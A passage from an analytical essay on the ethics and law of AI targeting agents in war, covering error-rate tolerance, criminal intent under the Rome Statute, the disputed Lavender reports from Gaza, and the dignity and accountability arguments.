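Commanders intend civilian deaths if those deaths are their aim or their means to it, as when they shell a market to terrorize a town. If everyone in the market escaped, the attack would fail. Commanders who use the reference agent don't intend its errors, because a month without errors would not hinder their aims.

The people who deploy the agent do foresee its errors, however. A general who adopts it for a campaign of 1,000 attacks can be practically certain that it will mistake civilians for targets, without knowing which civilians. An officer who orders a single strike takes a 2 percent risk that the launcher on the screen is something else.

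The 20 strikes follow predictably from the decision to use the agent, so the general can't fairly call them bad luck. But near certainty of harm isn't enough to make that decision wrong, because any risky practice will almost certainly kill someone if people repeat it often enough. A government that opens a highway knows that people will die on it, and a force that wrongly struck only 1 target in 10,000 would still almost certainly hit civilians over 100,000 attacks. The general has to justify the size of the risk and who bears it, and explain why the force could not reduce it further.

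### Simpson and Müller's tolerance level

*Just War and Robots' Killings*, by the philosophers Simpson and Müller (2015), defends some autonomous weapons by comparing them with other engineered systems. Its central idea is the tolerance level, the degree of reliability a system ought to have. This depends on the cost of making the system safer, the system's value, the harm if it fails and who would suffer that harm. A bridge, for example, might have to last 100 years and carry vehicles of up to 5 tons. The builder is to blame if it collapses because he put too much sand in the concrete, but perhaps nobody is if the cause is rain of a kind that comes once in 300 years, because the money for a stronger bridge could have done more good elsewhere. Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is another tolerance level.

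A single failure doesn't always show whether a product exceeds its accepted failure rate. Suppose regulators accept that a malaria drug will make up to 1 patient in 1,000 hallucinate. They can't tell from one hallucinating patient whether the drug exceeds that limit, so they need the figures for all patients. If the drug stays within the limit, its maker may owe the patient compensation but is not to blame for selling it.

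Simpson and Müller think a weapon could be similar. In principle, a force might permissibly use one that attacked one noncombatant for every 100 combatants, and nobody would be to blame for those deaths if regulators, engineers and commanders had all done their part. The victims would still have had a right not to be attacked. Simpson and Müller borrow a distinction from the philosopher Judith Thomson, who held that people infringe a right when they act against it with good enough reason and violate it when they do so without one.

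Simpson and Müller themselves point out several obvious weaknesses in the analogy. Drivers choose to cross a bridge and benefit from it, but civilians in a war zone haven't agreed to the risk from a new weapon. The soldiers who send the weapon instead of going themselves seem to gain safety by putting the civilians at risk. Simpson and Müller imagine a version of the children's novel *The Wind in the Willows* in which only Toads own cars. The other animals gain nothing from the cars, so someone, usually a Toad, is to blame whenever a car hits one of them.

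Reducing total deaths does not by itself justify deploying the weapon, because how the risk is distributed also matters. Simpson and Müller adapt an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a small risk of death.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
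| Shift risk to a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| Remove half the population's risk and halve the rest | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Shifting the risk saves more lives than halving it, but a million people would then face five times their original risk to make others safer. Simpson and Müller accept that this is objectionable, because precautions must be justifiable to each person exposed. They compare a sufficiently good weapon to the policy in the last row, because the attacker's soldiers face no risk and the enemy's civilians face less than they would from human soldiers. Similarly, a new dam might collapse on the villagers below it, but they still benefit if the river used to be more dangerous.

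Simpson and Müller therefore require that an autonomous weapon put enemy civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and that this risk be as low as technology allows. They don't claim that meeting these conditions always makes a weapon permissible.

### Whether military agents fit the analogy

Even with a lower error rate, the reference agent would fail Simpson and Müller's test if the force attacked so much more often that the total risk to civilians rose.

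An agent can also lower the total number of wrongful deaths while making some people much less safe. Suppose 10,000 civilians drive in a district, 100 of them in well-drilling trucks. With human crews, every driver has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in a wrongful strike, so about 10 will die. An agent that confuses drilling trucks with launchers might kill 4 of those 100 drivers and only 1 of the other 9,900. It halves the number of deaths but makes a drilling-truck driver's risk 40 times as high. The force could not justify this to those drivers, so it would have to keep the agent away from drilling trucks or find another way to check them.

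The comparison with human soldiers is also valid only if the war would happen anyway. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that weapons of this kind might make governments too willing to fight. Civilians in a war that would not otherwise have begun gain nothing from the agent's accuracy, because the proper comparison for them is with peace.

Civilians usually can't sue a foreign force that bombs them. If a bridge falls, the victims' families can sue the builder, and voters can remove the officials who approved it. The threat of lawsuits and lost elections discourages builders and officials from accepting too much risk. Simpson and Müller want governments to test and license these weapons, but the licensing government's own soldiers would benefit from them, and the civilians at risk can't vote in its elections. This is a good reason not to let the attacker alone decide what rate of wrongful harm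 is tolerable, but it doesn't show that every rate is intolerable.

### Artillery and human soldiers

Armies have always relied on weapons and people they knew would sometimes fail. Shells land off target, and in a long war some soldiers will shoot the wrong person. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) quotes Heller's example of a normally reliable missile that malfunctions and kills civilians, as one probably will at some point in a long conflict. Heller holds that a soldier who fired it without suspecting a malfunction is not a criminal.

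This is a strong reply to anyone who objects only that the system has a known error rate. By that standard, no state could defend itself, because even the best human team in the reference case makes wrongful strikes in 4 of every 100 attacks. The standard would also let an army avoid guilt by never testing its agents or soldiers.

But the reply doesn't make every rate of wrongful harm acceptable, and commanders who learn how an agent fails take on new duties. Once testers discover that an agent mistakes drilling trucks for launchers, later strikes on drilling trucks are no longer unforeseen malfunctions. Commanders who keep using the agent in the same way are choosing to accept a harm they could reduce.

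### The crime of attacking civilians

An agent that errs often enough is a weapon nobody can aim as the law requires, and using it breaches the ban on indiscriminate attacks. States haven't agreed on what error rate is too high. Bo, a specialist in international criminal law, asks whether 50 or 70 percent would be and finds no consensus.

A breach of the law of war is not necessarily a crime by any individual. Article 8 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), lists war crimes, including intentionally directing attacks against civilians and intentionally launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. As Bo explains in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), the statute has no separate crime of indiscriminate attack or of failing to take precautions. Judges have partly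 closed this gap by treating some indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did so in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, as did the ICC in the case of the Congolese rebel commander Bosco Ntaganda.

Prosecutors must also prove the mental element of the crime, meaning what the accused knew and wanted. Article 30 generally requires intent and knowledge. For a consequence such as a death, the accused must have meant to cause it or been aware that it would occur "in the ordinary course of events". Lawyers divide the weaker state of mind, awareness that it might occur, into recklessness and dolus eventualis. Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Dolus eventualis, a concept from continental European law, means foreseeing a harmful result as a real possibility and accepting it.

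The following table applies Bo's account of the law to an officer who orders a strike on a vehicle that turns out to be a civilian bus.

| State of mind | What the officer thinks | Enough under Additional Protocol I? | Enough under the Rome Statute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | "I want to hit civilians" | Yes | Yes |
| Indirect intent | "I don't want to, but it is almost certainly a bus" | Yes | Yes |
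| Dolus eventualis | "It may be a bus, and I accept that" | Yes | Disputed |
| Recklessness | "It may be a bus, but I'll take the chance" | Yes, as interpreted | No |

If prosecutors charged the general whose 1,000 attacks were practically certain to include wrongful strikes, they could argue that those strikes were bound to happen in the ordinary course of events over the campaign. The general's lawyers would reply that the crime is directing an attack at civilians, and that each attack was aimed at a suspected launcher and had only a 2 percent chance of being wrong. The defense has the better argument, because the prosecutors' reasoning would make anyone who led a long enough campaign with ordinary crews a war criminal. In her 2025 article, Bo also cites a 2008 ICC decision in the Katanga case for an even stricter requirement of direct intent.

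*Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap* (Bo, 2021) argues that a broader reading of the crime, including recklessness and dolus eventualis, would better capture the guilt of someone who knowingly accepts the risk of killing civilians in an AI-supported attack. But it finds that most cases would fail even on this reading, because working with a machine changes what operators perceive and understand about the risk.

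A measured error rate would remove part of that difficulty. An officer who has read that an agent is wrong in 2 of every 100 attacks can't claim to have been unaware of the risk. The same figure could help the defense, though, because recklessness requires an unjustified risk and the state had approved this one. Error rates for specific conditions would help prosecutors more. If the officer knew that the agent was wrong 30 percent of the time at dusk and ordered a strike at dusk without opening the video, the state's approval of the average rate would be a weak defense.

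Many operators will supervise an attack instead of ordering it. In an example from Bo, a weapon programmed to attack tanks hits a bus full of civilians, and its operator fails to stop it. Most national criminal laws treat such a failure like an act if the person had a duty to prevent the harm. Negotiators deleted a provision on omissions from the Rome Statute, and scholars disagree about what the deletion means. Bo reported in May 2025 that nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another AI targeting system, so no court had tested these arguments in such a case.

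### What officers and the army said about Lavender

The best-known account of an army accepting a known error rate concerns Israel's war in Gaza, which began in October 2023. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) draws on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who described a system called Lavender that marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected members of the armed groups Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. As they described it, Lavender is not a language-model agent, but its use raises the same question about known errors.

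According to the officers, the army knew that about 10 percent of Lavender's decisions were errors, yet early in the war it did not require anyone to examine the underlying intelligence. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was male. An officer quoted by Common Dreams said most mistakes happened because a suspect had passed his phone to a relative or a stranger. Ynetnews reported that, according to the sources, the army approved extensive use of Lavender after random sampling put its accuracy at 90 percent. If so, the army applied a crude outcome standard by measuring the system's accuracy and deciding it was good enough.

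The army denied the central claims. In a statement listed in the AI Incident Database as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it said that it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said that its rules require analysts to verify each target independently and require a separate assessment of expected civilian harm for each strike. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) found the two accounts partly compatible and treated what happened after the software's initial analysis as the main issue.

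Later work has added detail without settling the dispute. Human Rights Watch found in *Questions and Answers* (2024) that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak, who published a legal analysis of Lavender in June 2026, said in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026) that Lavender compares everyone in Gaza with a few confirmed militants and gives each person a score from 1 to 100. The army can choose the score above which a person becomes a target. Lowering this threshold produces more targets on weaker evidence, so an error rate sampled at one threshold does not apply at another.

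Abraham and Rachel Szor's *‘NAZA’* (2026) describes the documentary they released in September 2026. The film's title is the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. According to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026), the film draws on 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel, four times as many as the first report. But Abraham worked on both, and Rehak also relies partly on journalists' investigations. In 2026, The Cove still described the error rate, review time and number of targets as disputed.

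If the officers' account is right, the army would fail Simpson and Müller's test even if human analysts erred more than 10 percent of the time. Officers knew that borrowed phones caused many mistakes, and a longer check could have caught some of them, so the risk was not as low as possible. The army says its analysts did carry out such checks. The moral judgment therefore depends more on what the reviewers did than on the 10 percent error rate.

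### A list made up mostly of civilians

If Lavender was wrong about 10 percent of the people it marked, and that rate held for its whole list of 37,000, it wrongly marked about 3,700 people. An error rate measured as a share of all civilians would mean something very different. Suppose a system scans one million adults, of whom 2 percent are fighters, and flags 90 percent of the fighters and 5 percent of the civilians. It would flag 18,000 fighters and 49,000 civilians, so about 73 percent of the people it flagged would be civilians.

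| | Fighters | Civilians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults scanned | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 18,000 | 49,000 | 67,000 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 931,000 | 933,000 |

Of the 67,000 people flagged, 49,000, or 73 percent, are civilians, because the population has 49 civilians for every fighter. For 90 percent of the people flagged to be fighters, the system could wrongly flag only 2,000 civilians, or about 1 in 490, while finding as many fighters as before.

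If all the fighters are men and half the wrongly flagged civilians are women, a quick check that each person is male would remove 24,500 names, but 58 percent of the remaining list would still be civilian. A thorough review could do much better. If analysts approved 90 percent of the flagged fighters and only 5 percent of the flagged civilians, 16,200 fighters and 2,450 civilians would remain, so 13 percent of the list would be civilian. The analysts would need independent evidence to achieve this, since a borrowed phone that misled the software could also mislead them.

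Because the law presumes that a person is a civilian when in doubt, a flag from the unreviewed list could not justify an attack. An officer who knew the 73 percent figure and attacked anyway would be at least reckless. It is less clear whether the officer would have committed the crime of attacking civilians under the Rome Statute, because 73 percent falls short of practical certainty about any one person. A court could still infer from such a list that the officer was not really aiming at fighters, particularly if it followed the judgments that treat indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians.

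### Deaths outside the error rate

Abraham's sources also said that the army usually attacked marked men at home, often at night with their families present. Suppose 100 such strikes each kill the marked man and four civilian relatives, and 10 of the men were wrongly marked. The error rate is 10 percent, but 410 of the 500 dead, or 82 percent, are civilians.

A commander who knows the relatives are at home foresees their deaths in each strike, not just somewhere in the campaign. These deaths fall under the proportionality rule, and the Rome Statute makes them criminal only if the commander knew the harm would be clearly excessive. The army said it does not carry out strikes if it expects excessive harm, and rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

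Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that judging attacks one at a time reveals almost nothing about the overall result once an army produces targets by the thousand. The Israeli army said it had struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026, a count that does not separate fighters from civilians.

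Ben Daniel believes that Israel's leaders intended mass killing and that AI gave them the means. If that is right, a tolerance level is irrelevant, because it can excuse only harm that people are trying to avoid. If the deaths were unintended, the people who set the score threshold, the permitted civilian harm and the pace of attack still largely determined how many civilians died. An outcome standard that covered only misidentified targets would leave most of those choices unregulated.

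## The dignity argument

The dignity argument holds that letting a machine choose whom to kill wrongs the person it chooses, even if the choice is accurate and lawful. It therefore applies even to a soldier whom an agent correctly identifies as a soldier, and whom a lower error rate would not help. This makes it the main argument for requiring human judgment in the reference case, where a human reviewer raises wrongful strikes from 2 to 3 in every 100 attacks.

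*The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018) cites the ICRC's distinction between objections based on the limits of technology and objections that hold whatever machines can do. Better engineering could answer an objection about misidentified trucks, but not the dignity argument, which has several versions.

### The person as a data point

Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, argued that a machine "cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision" to use force, even if it is more accurate than a person. In passages that Heller quotes, Heyns wanted a human to "decide afresh" each time, because anyone a machine selects becomes "an object eligible for mechanized targeting". An agent compares reports and images with a pattern, and someone dies because the match is close enough. Heyns thought that the people in whose name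 a state kills lose dignity too, because they give up the chance to make a moral decision.

The philosopher Peter Asaro reaches a similar conclusion from the nature of law. Sharkey (2018) explains in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* that Asaro thinks the law of war needs interpretation, unlike the rules of chess. In his view, someone must weigh the evidence, consider other readings of it and reach an informed opinion before taking a life. A defendant might similarly object to a verdict from software with an excellent record, on the grounds that a trial requires a judge.

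### Respect between enemies

*Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016) starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's claim that people must treat one another as persons even in war. On this view, soldiers can kill an enemy and still respect the enemy's humanity if they attack because of something that makes that person a legitimate target. Even asking whether someone is a civilian acknowledges that the person may have a right not to be attacked. When a machine launches the attack, this relationship between people seems to be missing, because nobody decides whether the target should live or die.

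### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argue in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* that nobody can reduce moral judgment to rules for a machine to follow. Language models have weakened this objection, because engineers train them largely on examples instead of writing out every rule. The paper's second objection is that even a machine that always reached the same answer as a good person could not kill for the reasons that justify killing, because it can't recognize anything as a reason.

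They compare such a machine to a sociopathic soldier who obeys the law of war but is unmoved by the moral reasons behind it. Any army will inevitably include some sociopaths, but a policy of recruiting them to fight would be disturbing, and deploying autonomous weapons is more like that policy.

Purves and colleagues think that a large enough benefit can outweigh this objection. In a passage that Heller quotes, they accept that cutting civilian casualties from 10,000 to 1,000 might well do so. Their view falls between judging by outcomes alone and requiring human judgment regardless of outcomes. Over 1,000 attacks, the reference agent would make about 20 wrongful strikes acting alone and about 30 with a reviewer. Purves and colleagues give no way to tell whether avoiding ten wrongful strikes is a large enough benefit.

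### The argument in steps

A strict version of the argument from respect runs as follows:

1. Even in war, people may intentionally kill someone only in a way that respects that person's humanity.
2. Such respect requires a human being to judge that this person is a legitimate target.
3. When an agent selects the target by itself, no human being makes that judgment.
4. So the killing fails to respect the target's humanity, even if the target is lawful.
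5. No reduction in errors can make up for this failure.
6. So a human being must judge each target, however accurate the agent is.

Purves and colleagues would say that fewer errors can sometimes make up for the failure. Sparrow questions whether human judgment is absent when an agent selects the target. Heller, the argument's most thorough critic, doubts that ordinary killing in war involves this kind of respect.

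### Shells, bombers and torpedoes

Heller argues that victims of a shell or a distant bomber get no more recognition than victims of an autonomous weapon, so if anonymous killing violates dignity, much of modern warfare already does. The crew of a B-52 at 25,000 feet see no faces, and soldiers who fire a barrage aim at an area, not at anyone in it. Heller adds that most drone killings have been "signature strikes" on groups of men who fit a pattern associated with terrorism but whose identities are unknown.

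The best reply is that a weapon that misses differs from a system that decides whom to attack. A gunner who chooses to fire at a rocket launcher may hit a farmhouse that nobody chose as a target. But if an agent marks a farmer as a fighter, the farmer dies because of the agent's assessment of him. A real fighter whom the agent identifies correctly also dies because of its assessment, whereas soldiers under a bomber die because a person decided to attack their position.

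This reply distinguishes agents from ordinary shells and bombs, but not from every accepted weapon. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks out any submarine within range and can kill its crew. A defender of the dignity argument could reject the torpedo too, or could say that a helicopter crew who fire it at a sonar contact have already made most of the decision. The second answer is plausible, but it makes the wrong a matter of degree, depending on how much is left undecided at launch. Sending an agent to search a town for fighters leaves much more undecided than firing a torpedo does, but sending one to attack a single trench for ten minutes may not.

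Signature strikes are a harder case for the dignity argument. In those strikes, people chose targets by matching them to a pattern, so anyone who objects to treating targets as data points should also object when human officers do it. That position is consistent, but it condemns a method of killing that people use, as well as a kind of machine.

### Whether the commander does the killing

Sparrow doubts the dignity argument because a machine may be only a tool, in which case the officer who launches it does the killing. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometers away probably doesn't know who is there either. If that officer can still respect the people under attack, perhaps a commander who sends out an agent can too.

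Heller goes further and argues that autonomous weapons don't decide anything, but only carry out targeting rules that people gave them, such as an instruction to fire when an image matches a database with more than 95 percent probability. This describes an agent built on a language model poorly, because nobody writes a rule telling it how to weigh an intercepted message against a blurred video. Sparrow notes that the more people praise a machine's ability to make complex decisions, the harder it is to believe that it merely transmits its commander's intention.

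The ICRC made a related point in a 2018 report. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly which target it will attack, or where or when, so they arguably don't apply their intent to each attack. Heller answers that the same is true of barrage fire.

Because of these doubts, Sparrow turns to convention. What counts as disrespect depends partly on what people in a society understand an act to express. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead person no suffering, yet it is a war crime because it expresses contempt. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to robots that kill, and argues that sending a robot to kill people treats them like vermin.

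This argument is more modest, and it can't permanently justify requiring human judgment regardless of an agent's reliability, because the objection would lapse if people came to see an accurate agent as no more insulting than a guided missile. It is also unclear whose attitudes count if the attacker's society and the target's disagree. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a published reply with the same main title, calls the distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones illusory, and suggests that using autonomous weapons can be consistent with respect if they kill fewer civilians.

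### What the people at risk would choose

Given the choice, civilians would probably choose the reference agent over the best human team, because it makes half as many wrongful strikes. Heller adds that people under a falling bomb can't tell whether a human or a machine released it. Some might prefer a machine, since it would not kill them out of racial or religious hatred. It seems strange to protect people's dignity by exposing them to a greater risk of death that they would refuse.

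Sparrow replies that such a choice is not real consent, so it doesn't give the attacker permission to endanger civilians. The attacker is in effect telling people who may bear no responsibility for the war to accept the machine or face heavily armed 19-year-olds.

Civilians who prefer the safer system have not consented to it, but their preference is still a reason to use it, so most of the objection stands. Similarly, someone who hands a mugger their wallet to avoid a beating has not consented to the theft, but it would be even worse for the mugger to beat them anyway. Supporters of the strict dignity argument have to say that civilians' preference, however strong a reason, is never enough to justify using the system.

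### Several meanings of one word

Sharkey finds that writers use "dignity" for quite different things. It can mean a worth that every human being has and nobody can lose, or a standing that humiliation can destroy. In the second sense, people say that concentration camps robbed prisoners of their dignity, although the prisoners' worth as human beings never changed. Heyns himself relied on Kant in some works and on the African Charter's rights to life and dignity in another.

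The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, whose criticism Sharkey summarizes, wants to limit the term "dignity" to a set of individual rights, including the rights not to be severely humiliated and not to be used merely as a means to other people's ends. Birnbacher denies that death by machine is humiliating in itself. He accepts that constant fear of an unpredictable weapon could cause enough mental pain to violate a civilian's dignity, but remotely piloted drones can cause such fear too. Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, warns that merely asserting a threat to dignity begs the question.

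Defenders can answer this criticism by describing the wrong without using the word "dignity", as the numbered argument above does. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) separates two claims that people often combine under that word. The status claim is that nobody may reduce a person to an object of calculation. The agency claim is that decisions about fundamental rights must come from accountable human deliberation. A human analyst who ranked people by a crude score would violate the status claim even if no machine were involved. An agent that examined each person's circumstances in great detail might satisfy the status claim and still violate the agency claim.

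Sharkey concludes that autonomous weapons offend against dignity in several ways, but that other weapons do too. Sharkey supports a ban on autonomous weapons but advises campaigners not to rely on dignity alone, and finds arguments about what machines can't do more convincing. Those arguments could become less convincing as agents improve, and the dignity argument would then matter most.

### The idealized soldier

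Heller's complaint that critics compare machines with an idealized soldier also applies to the dignity argument. Few people in a firefight reflect on the value of the life they are about to take, because most are trying to survive. Killing from a distance doesn't always trouble the person who does it either. Heller cites studies that found far lower rates of post-traumatic stress among drone operators than among soldiers in close combat. Many human killings therefore lack respect if respect requires serious thought, and requiring only that a human be present would make respect mean very little.

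A defender can reply that a duty doesn't disappear because people often fail to fulfill it. A soldier who kills without a thought could have taken the killing seriously and deserves criticism for not doing so, but it makes no sense to criticize a torpedo for that. The example of the sociopathic soldier illustrates a similar point, that tolerating some failures is different from adopting a system in which nobody could fulfill the duty.

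The dignity argument supports the ideal of human judgment, but not every rule that puts a person in the process. If the reviewer in the reference case approves targets without thinking about them, the additional errors still harm civilians, and nobody receives the respect that was supposed to justify accepting those errors.

### Soldiers or civilians

Birnbacher thinks civilians have the best claim to protection on grounds of dignity, because soldiers know what war involves and may be able to opt out. This reasoning hardly applies to conscripts. Sparrow is explicitly concerned with "the humanity of our enemies", which includes enemy soldiers.

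In principle the dignity argument protects both civilians and soldiers, but it matters most for soldiers. An outcome standard already counts a civilian's death as an error, but it gives no weight to the life of a soldier whom the agent identifies correctly. The law requires little individual consideration of that soldier either, since an attacker may generally kill a uniformed enemy even while the enemy sleeps. Requiring a person to consider each soldier before an attack would therefore go beyond the ordinary duty of distinction.

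The dignity argument can conflict with civilian safety. If a reviewer considers every target but increases the number of wrongful strikes, soldiers receive more recognition and more civilians die. Defenders of "humans regardless" rarely describe the tradeoff in these terms, but their position commits them to it in the reference case.

### The argument in recent campaigns

*A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, makes the dignity argument in its strict form. In a passage that Common Dreams quotes, it states that the dignity concerns would remain even if autonomous weapons "could feasibly make no errors in outcomes". Human Rights Watch reported that it distributed the report at a UN meeting in May 2025.

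In its September 2026 statement to the UN expert group, Human Rights Watch urged states, without mentioning dignity, to adopt the draft text, attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control", and eventually prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. States can accept this language for legal, practical or moral reasons, which may help in a body that works by consensus.

In November, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric (2026) also emphasized control, telling the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control". The ICRC (2026) regretted that the Review Conference that month failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty. On December 3, the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), whose title makes no exception for accurate machines, called for a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

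A ban limited to weapons that target people fits the data-point version of the argument better than Sparrow's version. A weapon that targets tanks doesn't classify anyone as a fighter, but it kills the crew without a human having considered them.

### Agents that only advise

The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* argues that people preserve respect to the extent that they still make the decision to kill, or act on the output of a decision-support system. On a lenient reading, an officer's signature on an agent's proposal would be enough, though versions of the dignity argument differ in what they require of that officer.

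| Version | What a person must do | Is a ten-second approval enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Data point (Heyns, Asaro) | Weigh the evidence about this target and decide afresh | No |
| Respect (Sparrow) | Direct the attack at this target as a person | Only if launching a tool can itself show respect |
| Right reasons (Purves and colleagues) | Attack for the reasons that justify killing this target | Only if the officer has such reasons, beyond the agent's recommendation |

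An officer who spends ten seconds confirming that a name is on a list has not considered the person. The same would be true of the 20-second checks that Israeli officers described in connection with Lavender, if their disputed account is right. Considering the target requires looking at evidence about the particular person or vehicle and being able to reach a different conclusion. In the launcher example, that might mean watching the video, asking who is in the truck and deciding whether they are soldiers.

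The dignity argument requires that someone consider the target, but that person need not be the one who signs the order. The F-16 pilot who relied on a targeting cell did not examine the target, but members of the cell did. An agent could gather the evidence for such a cell without breaching this requirement. The chain would breach it if everyone assumed that someone else had examined the target.

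Meeting this requirement may take less staff time than critics of human review suggest. Someone has to consider only the targets that a force attacks, not the thousands that an agent can propose. At the pace of US strikes in the war with Iran, spending ten minutes on each target would occupy about seven officers on eight-hour shifts, although the delay would still be a problem in emergencies.

Even careful officers may see only the evidence the agent selected. If it leaves out a report that the man in a targeted truck is a drilling engineer, they may consider his case carefully and still mistake him for a soldier. To make the fresh decision Heyns demands, officers therefore need to see some evidence the agent did not select. Reviewers need the same kind of evidence to catch errors. In *Robots and Respect Revisited*, Sparrow has since shifted his focus from autonomous weapons to autonomous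 military operations. If agents planned a whole operation, officers might consider every target in it without anyone having decided why the force should attack those people at all.

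## The accountability argument

Many people want a human officer to consider a target before an attack mainly because that officer can answer for the attack afterwards. They fear a responsibility gap, a wrongful harm for which it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. If agents create such gaps, using them might be unjustified even when they make half as many wrongful strikes as the best human team.

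The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). We normally hold people responsible only for what they could foresee and control. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could foresee. Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines or accept harms for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

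### Programmer, commander and machine

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned a similar worry into an argument against autonomous weapons. Sparrow imagines a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Nothing has malfunctioned. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, but it is hard to say who should face one here:

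1. A war can be just only if it is possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths in it, especially those of civilians.
2. The programmers are not responsible for choices that the system learned to make and that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander is not responsible, because orders influence what the system attacks but don't determine it.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish something that can't suffer.
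5. So nobody is responsible when the system kills wrongfully.
6. So it is wrong to use the system, however rarely it does so.

Sparrow defends the opening premise partly as a matter of respect, because relatives of the dead are entitled to know who is responsible and why that person acted. The premise also has a practical basis, since courts can't deter war crimes if they can't identify the criminals. Sparrow objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame for the deaths they cause, though he accepts that some wartime deaths are blameless accidents.

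Simpson and Müller call this the "responsibility trilemma" and consider it the most important argument against autonomous weapons. The argument applies only to systems that choose their own targets. Sparrow allows that using a merely unpredictable weapon may be like firing long-range artillery, where the commanding officer is responsible for shells that land off target. An agent built on a language model does much more than a shell, since it selects which reports to rely on and which vehicles to flag, but it is unclear whether it makes decisions in Sparrow's sense.

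*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that the idea of a machine that makes genuine decisions but bears no responsibility for them is incoherent. Sparrow replies that child soldiers are already in that position. They choose whom to shoot, so their commanders don't fully control them, yet they are too young to deserve punishment. A child assassin might be more likely to kill the right person than a bomb dropped from a great height, so reliability doesn't remove the accountability objection.

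### Four kinds of responsibility

"Responsible" can mean several things, and a gap in one kind of responsibility need not be a gap in all of them.

| Kind | What it requires | After an agent's mistaken strike |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | Someone acted badly and could have done otherwise | Likely if people ignored a known weakness, doubtful if everyone took proper care |
| Criminal guilt | Proof of a defined crime, including the accused's state of mind | Rare |
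| Liability to compensate | A link to the harm, with or without fault | The state can pay even if no individual did wrong |
| Duty to explain | Access to the facts and the power to change what happens next | Possible with good records, harder if the model's reasoning is obscure |

Sparrow rules out holding the machine responsible because it cannot be punished. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes the objection as having "no appropriate subject of punishment". This problem affects blame and guilt, but a state can compensate a family without punishing anyone. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when the Vincennes shot down their airliner, without admitting legal liability.

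Agents may pose a bigger problem for the duty to explain. It makes sense to ask a pilot why a truck looked like a launcher, even though the pilot may lie or forget. An agent will also answer, but its answer may not match the process that led to its conclusion. Victims' relatives could then learn who approved the strike and how much compensation they will receive, but not why the agent picked that truck.

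### What a commander answers for

Sparrow's argument is weakest where it excuses the commander. A police officer who releases a dog into a crowd doesn't choose whom it bites, but still answers for releasing it there. A general who fields the reference agent likewise answers for that decision, having accepted its known error rate and chosen the area, the targets and the period of use.

If it is wrong to deploy a system whose killings nobody can answer for, then whoever deploys it has done something wrong and can answer for deploying it. The comparison with child soldiers supports this. In 2012, the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children and using them in combat. The children's own choices did not excuse Lubanga for putting them there.

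Sparrow worries that this would punish commanders for actions they didn't control. If the general took an unjustified risk with a family's lives, it is fair to hold the general responsible for taking that risk, but not to treat the general as having personally chosen to kill that family.

This leaves a smaller gap that is hard to close. Suppose a careful commander sends out a well-trained soldier who murders prisoners. The soldier is to blame, though the commander may not be. If a well-tested agent kills the prisoners instead, the commander may still not be to blame, and there is no soldier to put on trial. The doctrine of command responsibility doesn't clearly help, because it holds commanders liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, and an agent can't commit a crime.

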